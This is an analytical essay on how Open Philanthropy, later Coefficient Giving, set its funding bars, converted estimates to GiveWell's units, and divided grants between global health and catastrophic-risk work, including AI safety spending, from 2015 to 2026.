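The bar nominally stayed at 1,000x between 2019 and 2021, but it fell by about 20% in practice because the new weights made a typical mix of GiveWell's programmes look about 25% better. The effect was this small because about half of those programmes' benefit came from higher incomes, which the staff valued as before, and because the staff also began to count fewer lost years for a child's death. They now count the death of a child under five from malaria as 51 DALYs, rather than the 68 that Kenyan life tables would give. At 51 DALYs, a grant with no other benefit can spend up to $5,100 to prevent such a death under a 1,000x bar, or $2,550 under a 2,000x bar.

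A funder's bar can rise because it has less money or because it has found better grants. Berger and Oehlsen gave both reasons for the increase in 2023. Available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and the staff planned to give GHW less than they had expected to. The staff had also found more highly cost-effective grants in new programmes such as South Asian air quality.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar, mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more money for this work in future. More money later would make the last dollar less valuable, so weaker grants become worth making today. Advances in AI were a secondary reason. If AI makes the world far richer, there may be less need for global health giving later, which also favours spending sooner. The amount that arrives depends on the value of volatile assets, the share of that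 value that goes to philanthropy soon, and how much of that share goes to GHW. Coefficient Giving thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as it was to be low or zero. If the money doesn't arrive, Coefficient Giving will have paid up to $100 per healthy year when it might have paid less by waiting.

The bar is also less exact than it looks in the table. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that its bar was within a factor of two of the right level, and every bar since then has been between about 1,000x and 2,100x. The bar does not decide every grant either. Berger and Oehlsen explained that GiveWell comes close to ranking all its options and funding them in order until the money runs out, while GHW staff mostly work within annual programme budgets. Earlier commitments fixed about 75% of the internal GHW spending planned for 2024. Berger and Oehlsen expected some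 grants to go ahead even though the leadership thought they were below the bar, and they expected the bar to matter most when deciding whether to start a new programme.

### Converting to GiveWell's units

GiveWell's unit was originally the value of a gift to GiveDirectly, so 10x for GiveWell was about 1,000x for Open Philanthropy. This conversion rate has since more than doubled. New health weights in 2021 raised it from 100 to about 130 for a typical mix of GiveWell's grants. In 2022, researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. Open Philanthropy's method gave figures 18% higher for the same grants, so the staff multiplied GiveWell's estimates by 1.18 to make them comparable.

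They repeated the exercise in 2025. Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times GiveWell's for Coefficient Giving's own grants. GiveWell was more sceptical about the chances of success in policy and research. The staff gave both sides' views equal weight and raised the correction to 1.6. They had also learned that 77% of the benefit of GiveWell's grants came through health, not the 50% they had assumed, and they value health relative to income 25% more than GiveWell does. Together, these changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. Multiplying 130 by 1.18 and 1.44 gives about 221, which matches the published rate of 9x to roughly 2,000x.

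In 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff expected GiveWell's marginal grants to fall short of Open Philanthropy's own bar by up to 30%, and warned that if the gap lasted, that year's large commitment to GiveWell might be their last. They later decided the gap had closed, mainly because of the 44% revision. Whether GiveWell should get the next dollar therefore depended on how a few researchers reconciled two sets of rough estimates.

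By July 2026, GiveWell had lowered its threshold from 8x to 6x, but this was still higher than Coefficient Giving's new 1,000x bar, which is equivalent to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. On these figures, a grant that just qualifies at GiveWell does about a third more good per dollar than one that just qualifies at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving said it would consider raising its bar or moving more money to GiveWell if GiveWell did not lower its threshold further.

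### Why the same change moves some budgets more than others

Changing the bar affects only the grants near it. In this invented example, two programmes each have five possible grants of $10 million, each scored as a multiple of its programme's current bar.

| Possible grants | Funded now | If the bar halves | If the bar doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered: 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | $20 million | $50 million | $0 |
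| Spread out: 20, 8, 3, 0.3, 0.1 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

Returns on GiveWell's recommendations fall slowly as funding grows, because delivering more nets or vitamin supplements costs about as much per child as before. GiveWell also has many other donors, who can pay for its best opportunities and leave Open Philanthropy those close to the bar. Research and advocacy depend more on a few good people, and returns drop quickly once those people have funding. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that doubling the money for GiveWell's recommendations would reduce the value of the next dollar by 23%. For research and advocacy they assumed something closer to logarithmic returns, under which doubling the money halves that value. On these assumptions, halving the bar would justify about twice as much money for research and advocacy, but more than six times as much for GiveWell's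 recommendations. When the markets fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy therefore argued that its GiveWell allocation should respond more than proportionally, and that its less elastic areas should respond less.

The staff made this argument about GiveWell and the rest of their work, not about GHW and GCR as wholes. It probably extends to GCR, where fields are small, specialists are scarce and other large donors are few. If so, GHW's total will rise and fall more than GCR's when the donors' wealth changes, even if nobody changes their mind about which matters more. But GCR also has grants near its bar, as its staff found when they had to raise the bar in 2023.

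### A bar for catastrophic risks

GCR staff would ideally measure how far each grant reduces existential risk, the risk of extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described an early attempt to do this on 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", something that could absorb a very large sum with roughly constant returns. AI safety was too small a field, so she chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines against whole families of viruses, faster detection and stockpiles.

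She assumed that the world will eventually be able to contain new pathogens quickly. If funding brings that ability forward from 2041 to 2040, it removes part of one year's existential risk from biology. She put the cost at about $200 trillion per world saved, which is less than two years of the world's economic output. Actual spending would be in the billions, and at that rate $20 billion would cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

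Cotra meant this as a conservative figure, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. But a lower bound is of little use for choosing grants. It can justify rejecting a grant that does less good than the bound, but the last dollar may do far more good than that, so staff would need an upper bound to show that a grant beats it. In 2021 they were short of good longtermist grants, so they needed to know which grants to accept more than which to reject.

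But Cotra was trying to find out whether longtermists could use all the money if they got it. It is hard to justify doubling a worldview's budget if the extra money would achieve nothing, and her estimate suggested that longtermists could always find something worthwhile to buy. How worthwhile depends on the value of future generations. $200 trillion divided among the roughly eight billion people alive today is $25,000 a life, about five times what GiveWell's top charities spend to prevent a death. The floor therefore supports a larger GCR budget only if one gives substantial weight to people not yet born or thinks the actual grants are much better than the floor.

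Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, wrote that she was trying to estimate how much the last longtermist dollar could reduce existential risk from AI. Timing was a further difficulty. Under a simple model, a global health funder should spend a fairly steady fraction of its money each year, but she expected the best opportunities in AI to come five or ten years before transformative AI. A longtermist funder might therefore save for years, then spend heavily in a short period whose date nobody knows.

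Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a source of funding for the same causes. Staff set the new bar by ranking past grants instead of estimating value per dollar. Karnofsky wrote that the attempts he had seen at such estimates had not produced recommendations he believed in or understood well enough to follow. The staff ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by funders associated with FTX, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers. New grants as good as those in tiers 1 to 4 would get funding, and grants comparable to those in tier 5 would get it only under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate.

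About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months met the stricter standard, and about 70% met the looser one. Karnofsky's best single estimate was 55%, so nearly half of the recent grantmaking would not have qualified. He still expected longtermist spending to hold steady or grow, because many more good projects now had no other funders.

The staff set the bar by working backwards from a budget. They assumed longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of all the money, then looked for a rate of spending that, if roughly doubled, would use up that share in about 20 years. The bar cannot be evidence for the split, since they had to assume a split to calculate it.

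Open Philanthropy defined the tiers using particular grants and did not publish the list. Some readers asked for the list so that outsiders could challenge longtermist decisions as they can challenge GiveWell's, and several grantees offered to let their own rankings be published. Others replied that publishing the list would take up senior staff's time and strain relationships with grantees, and that readers would put too much weight on a hurried ranking that might easily be off by a tier.

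## How the split changed from 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy published a total for most years but rarely a figure for each portfolio, and its staff changed what they counted. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky called a grant "recommended" once he and Tuna had approved it, often before the grantee signed an agreement, and he left the money for GiveWell's charities out of the total. He also left it out in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* and *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, where he combined GiveWell's top charities with "incubation grants" to charities that might join them later. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* and later reports include GiveWell's charities in their totals.

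Subtracting Open Philanthropy's 2021 support for GiveWell's recommendations from its total grants probably understates its other giving. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported over $400 million in grants and $300 million in support for GiveWell's recommendations, which would leave roughly $100 million to cover AI, biosecurity, farm animals, science and the $50 million launch of an independent criminal justice funder. But part of the $300 million had not yet become grants. Berger (2021) explained in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that GiveWell expected to carry roughly $100 million of that year's funds into 2022.

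Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts approved GHW grants at over $400 million. Subtracting the GHW figure from the total does not give a reliable GCR figure either, because "directed" and "approved" may cover different grants and different donors' money.

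The clearest published split covers all funding through 2022. Roughly 70% went to Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) and 30% to the longtermist portfolio, now called Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023).

An empty cell in the table means no reliable figure is available. The GCR figures for 2016 and 2017 cover only AI and biosecurity. The AI figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only technical safety research and exclude AI policy and the training of new researchers.

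| Year | Total | GHW | GCR | AI within GCR | GiveWell allocation | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Under $20M, without GiveWell | | | | | Karnofsky; recommended |
| 2016 | Over $100M, plus GiveWell | | $32M (partial) | $11M | $50M | Karnofsky; recommended |
| 2017 | Over $100M, plus GiveWell | | $55M (partial) | $40M | $90M with incubation grants | Karnofsky; recommended |
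| 2018 | Over $100M, plus GiveWell | | | | $70M with incubation grants | Karnofsky; recommended |
| 2019 | Over $200M | | | | | Karnofsky; recommended |
| 2020 | Over $200M | | | | $100M | Karnofsky; recommended |
| 2021 | Over $400M | | | | $300M | Karnofsky and Berger; total recommended, GiveWell committed |
| 2022 | Over $650M | | | | $350M | Berger; total recommended, GiveWell allocated |
| 2023 | Over $750M | | | | $300M for three years | Berger, annual giving; Coefficient Giving, GiveWell committed |
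| 2024 | | | | $46M (partial) | $87M | Coefficient Giving, AI giving; Berger, GiveWell directed |
| 2025 | Over $1B | Over $400M | | $157M (partial) | | Coefficient Giving, total directed and AI giving; Coefficient Giving, GHW approved |
| 2026 | On course for $2B in September | | | | $1B | Smith's interview with Berger, total; Coefficient Giving, GiveWell committed |

### 2015 to 2020: saving for later

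Open Philanthropy's giving jumped in 2016 because its staff prioritised grantmaking over hiring that year. AI and biosecurity received at most 21% of the total, including the money for GiveWell's charities. In 2017 they received about 24% of roughly $230 million, the sum of Karnofsky's figures for each programme. AI's share rose from about 7% to 17%, but $30 million of the $40 million it received in 2017 was a single grant to the AI developer OpenAI. Without that grant, spending on AI would have fallen slightly.

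Karnofsky then held annual giving fairly steady while he tried to settle how much weight each worldview deserved. In 2018 the staff chose to save money for longtermist work, which Karnofsky considered "less shovel-ready", rather than expand near-termist budgets. GCR's share of grants in these years was therefore low partly because the staff planned to give it more money later.

The staff also based the GiveWell allocation on available capital rather than the year's budget. According to Coefficient Giving, they arrived at $64 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2018 by first assuming that 10% of available capital would eventually go to "straightforward charity".

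For 2020, Open Philanthropy used a Monte Carlo model, which simulates many possible futures, to decide how fast to spend its near-termist money. The inputs included how quickly grants become less effective as annual spending rises, how quickly good opportunities disappear as the world gets richer, how fast other donors will expand, and what investments will earn. Karnofsky reported that the model informed the decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's charities, nearly half of that year's total.

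### 2021 and 2022: growth in both portfolios

In November 2021 Berger tripled the GiveWell allocation to $300 million and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years. GiveWell had found many more cost-effective programmes. Berger also expected both Open Philanthropy's assets and similar giving by other donors to grow. Karnofsky and Berger wanted to double total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025.

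Then the stock market fell. GiveWell's charities got $350 million in 2022 instead of $500 million, and total giving rose by about 60% instead of doubling. Berger dropped the targets for later years.

GCR grantmaking increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, according to Berger, nearly doubling each year. The number of GCR programme staff only doubled over that period, so each handled about three and a half times as much money. Berger later concluded that he had hired too slowly.

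Before 2022, a lack of good grants had limited longtermist spending more than a lack of money had. By 2022, the staff thought longtermist fields could use more money, but the funder had just lost nearly half its assets. An extra dollar for one portfolio now had to come from the other, and that autumn the staff decided to reconsider the split.

### The review of 2022 and 2023

The staff were reacting to three events. One was the fall in assets, about half of which had been recovered by March 2024. Global health and wellbeing (GHW) grants cluster around the minimum cost-effectiveness for funding, so the staff thought a funder with less money should cut GHW more than global catastrophic risks (GCR).

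Another factor was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Berger said that, in hindsight, Open Philanthropy had "very wrongly" expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy's staff cut their estimate of all future philanthropic money for global catastrophic risks by more than half.

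They assumed logarithmic returns, as they usually do when data are poor, so halving a field's expected funding should double the value of the next dollar.

A hypothetical example shows how this can change one funder's budget. Suppose Open Philanthropy has $20 billion to divide, another donor will give $10 billion to GCR, and both portfolios have the same logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy's best split is $5 billion for GCR and $15 billion for GHW, which gives each portfolio $15 billion in total. If the other donor withdraws, the best split is $10 billion each. Open Philanthropy's GCR budget doubles, but total funding for each portfolio falls by a third.

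The expectation of FTX money had already affected individual grants. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a venue in Oxford for people working on catastrophic risks, when the field seemed to have plenty of money. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar for funding, and Open Philanthropy asked the charity that owned the building to sell it.

The third event was the sudden public interest in AI after ChatGPT. AI risk got more attention but still had few other large donors, and governments became more willing to act on it. Berger also concluded from the rapid progress in AI that avoiding bad outcomes from it mattered more than he had believed.

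The staff decided to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years, provided they could find enough grants above the higher bar they had set after FTX collapsed. They estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in less than two years, but there were early signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, they would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and they had not decided which.

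Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cut the GiveWell allocation to $100 million a year, less than a third of its 2022 level, but planned to maintain or increase spending on its own Global Health and Wellbeing programmes. It made the cut because newer programmes looked more cost-effective and GiveWell had become good at attracting other donors. The second reason turned out weaker than expected. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million from other sources in 2024, but Coefficient Giving later reported that GiveWell had raised $307 million.

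### Whether the review put both portfolios on one scale

Open Philanthropy proposed separate buckets in 2018 so that its staff wouldn't have to score every grant in the same units, though worldviews with outstanding opportunities "by their own lights" could get more capital. The argument from FTX fits that plan because GCR staff can say that their next dollar does twice as much good as they used to expect without comparing it to a dollar spent on bed nets. Berger's change of mind about AI also fits, because the plan let each bucket's share depend on how much was at stake under its worldview.

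The argument from falling assets is harder to reconcile with separate buckets. If each worldview had a fixed share of the capital, halving the assets would halve both buckets. GHW staff could halve their spending by raising their bar a little, while GCR staff would have to turn down grants far above their current bar. Shifting more of the loss to GHW is an improvement only if someone can compare the value of the GHW grants lost with that of the GCR grants saved.

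Even under the FTX argument, the staff needed some rate of exchange between the two kinds of giving to decide how much money to move. They could avoid stating one by treating the old split as correct and adjusting it for whatever had changed, but the old split was a poor starting point because it mostly reflected how many good longtermist grants they had been able to find. Berger published the reasons for the decision but not how much weight each carried, so an outsider can't tell why the staff chose to double GCR spending rather than raise it by half or triple it.

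Berger went further towards a single scale in his March 2026 letter, writing that the organisation had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that an extra dollar would do about the same amount of good in any fund. This is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's position that worldviews have no common scale, although "sometimes" leaves room for exceptions. In the same letter, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that some budget decisions across worldviews are still zero-sum.

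### AI spending since 2024

The planned expansion of GCR giving started slowly. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million (later revised to $46 million) to technical AI safety research, a pace Berger called too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier research grants. He also thought staff had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

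In 2025 the staff asked for research proposals, planning to spend at least $40 million, and simplified how they approved the grants. By the end of the year they had given $157 million to technical AI safety through more than 200 grants. This was at most 16% of everything the organisation directed that year, about the share all AI work received in 2017. AI's total share in 2025 was higher, because the $157 million excludes policy and training.

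Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers' time was scarce, and some teams would use it to set up organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. Some people Coefficient Giving wanted to hire could also earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. In July 2026, it said its work on transformative AI was still growing rapidly, but gave no amount.

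Total giving appears to have fallen in 2024. Berger reported an increase of over 50% in 2025. If the 2025 total was only just above $1 billion, the 2024 total was below about $670 million, compared with over $750 million in 2023. The fall may only reflect accounting, for example if the 2023 total included all three years of the GiveWell commitment.

### The $1 billion for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations, a little over 10% of what it expected to give in 2026. Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, which would put them slightly above their level at the end of 2021. Annual giving had more than doubled since 2021, so the donors were giving away a larger fraction of their wealth each year.

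Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion for the same reasons it had halved the GHW bar, mainly the future money it expected from Good Ventures and other donors. When returns diminish within each year, steady funding does more good than a small amount one year and a large amount the next. Good Ventures has cash now, while many of the other donors hold assets they can't yet sell, so it makes sense for Good Ventures to give first. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new countries before they can use larger sums. AI progress and the donors' wish to spend faster were lesser reasons.

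GiveWell was a convenient place to send the money because it can distribute large sums without taking much of Coefficient Giving's staff time. GiveWell had increased its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years and had already committed over $400 million by July, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Lowering its threshold explained only a small part of this growth, since GiveWell estimated that the change might add about $90 million in grants over the year. Berger also valued GiveWell's safer grants as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid disagreed because he thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured the benefits.

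Berger's 2021 plan also relied on growing assets and more giving by others, and both expectations proved wrong within a year. Open Philanthropy had planned to give GiveWell's charities $1.3 billion over 2021 to 2023. It provided about $750 million, counting a third of the three-year commitment towards 2023. This time Coefficient Giving has promised a one-off sum rather than large annual sums, so it has fewer plans to withdraw. GiveWell and its charities could still end up with staff and programmes that nobody will fund.

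Some critics in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good, would have put the money elsewhere. A few wanted more of it to go to other charity evaluators, including those that measure life satisfaction. Others preferred to train people and start organisations that could use the expected wave of donations, because an extra dollar given through GiveWell now does less good than before. Some also worried that the field already depends too much on two closely linked organisations, and that both now rely on the same volatile assets.

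Coefficient Giving accepted that GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness would fall, but responded to the broader complaint by saying that it was spending more almost everywhere. Berger had reported higher 2026 budgets for nearly every fund, and in September Coefficient Giving extended the surge to the whole GHW portfolio. It also invited proposals for new or larger funds, each with one manager responsible for a particular problem. It offered $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea and $10 million to $50 million or more to start operating at scale. It favoured funds that could eventually take in more than $100 million from other donors.

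That programme answers part of the criticism because it funds the kind of capacity the critics wanted. But rising budgets everywhere don't show that the extra $825 million for GiveWell was better spent there than it would have been in another fund.

### Comparing the grants with the planned shares of capital

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected at least half of its available capital to go to longtermist giving, but by the end of 2022 this work had received only 30% of grants. The two figures are compatible. The annual totals for 2016 to 2022 add up to about $2 billion, so longtermist work received about $600 million. If the donors eventually give away $20 billion, a hypothetical figure, longtermist giving could still reach half of the total by receiving 52% of the remaining $18 billion.

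Past grants constrain the planned split more as total giving grows. Coefficient Giving had given away about $7 billion by September 2026. If global catastrophic risk work received 35% of that, which is only a guess, it would need 58% of the remaining $13 billion to reach half of the total capital.

As a share of grants, GiveWell's portion is already well above the 10% planned in 2018. Commitments to its recommendations now exceed $2 billion, compared with about $7 billion in total giving. As a share of $20 billion in capital, $2 billion would meet the planned 10% without any further grants to GiveWell's charities.

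If the whole $1 billion counts towards the $2 billion expected for 2026, GiveWell's recommendations alone will make up half of the year's giving, and GCR will receive less than half. But some of GiveWell's money may count towards a later year, because the December forecast implied total giving of a little under $1.75 billion, and adding $825 million would bring it to about $2.5 billion, more than the $2 billion expected.

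Open Philanthropy may also have changed how it expected to divide its capital. In 2018, its staff expected longtermist work to receive the majority of all the money. When they reset the GCR bar after FTX collapsed, they assumed it would receive 30% to 50%. Berger wrote in 2024 that they would revisit the allocation before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving did not state a new allocation in its March letter or when it announced the larger GHW budgets in July and September.
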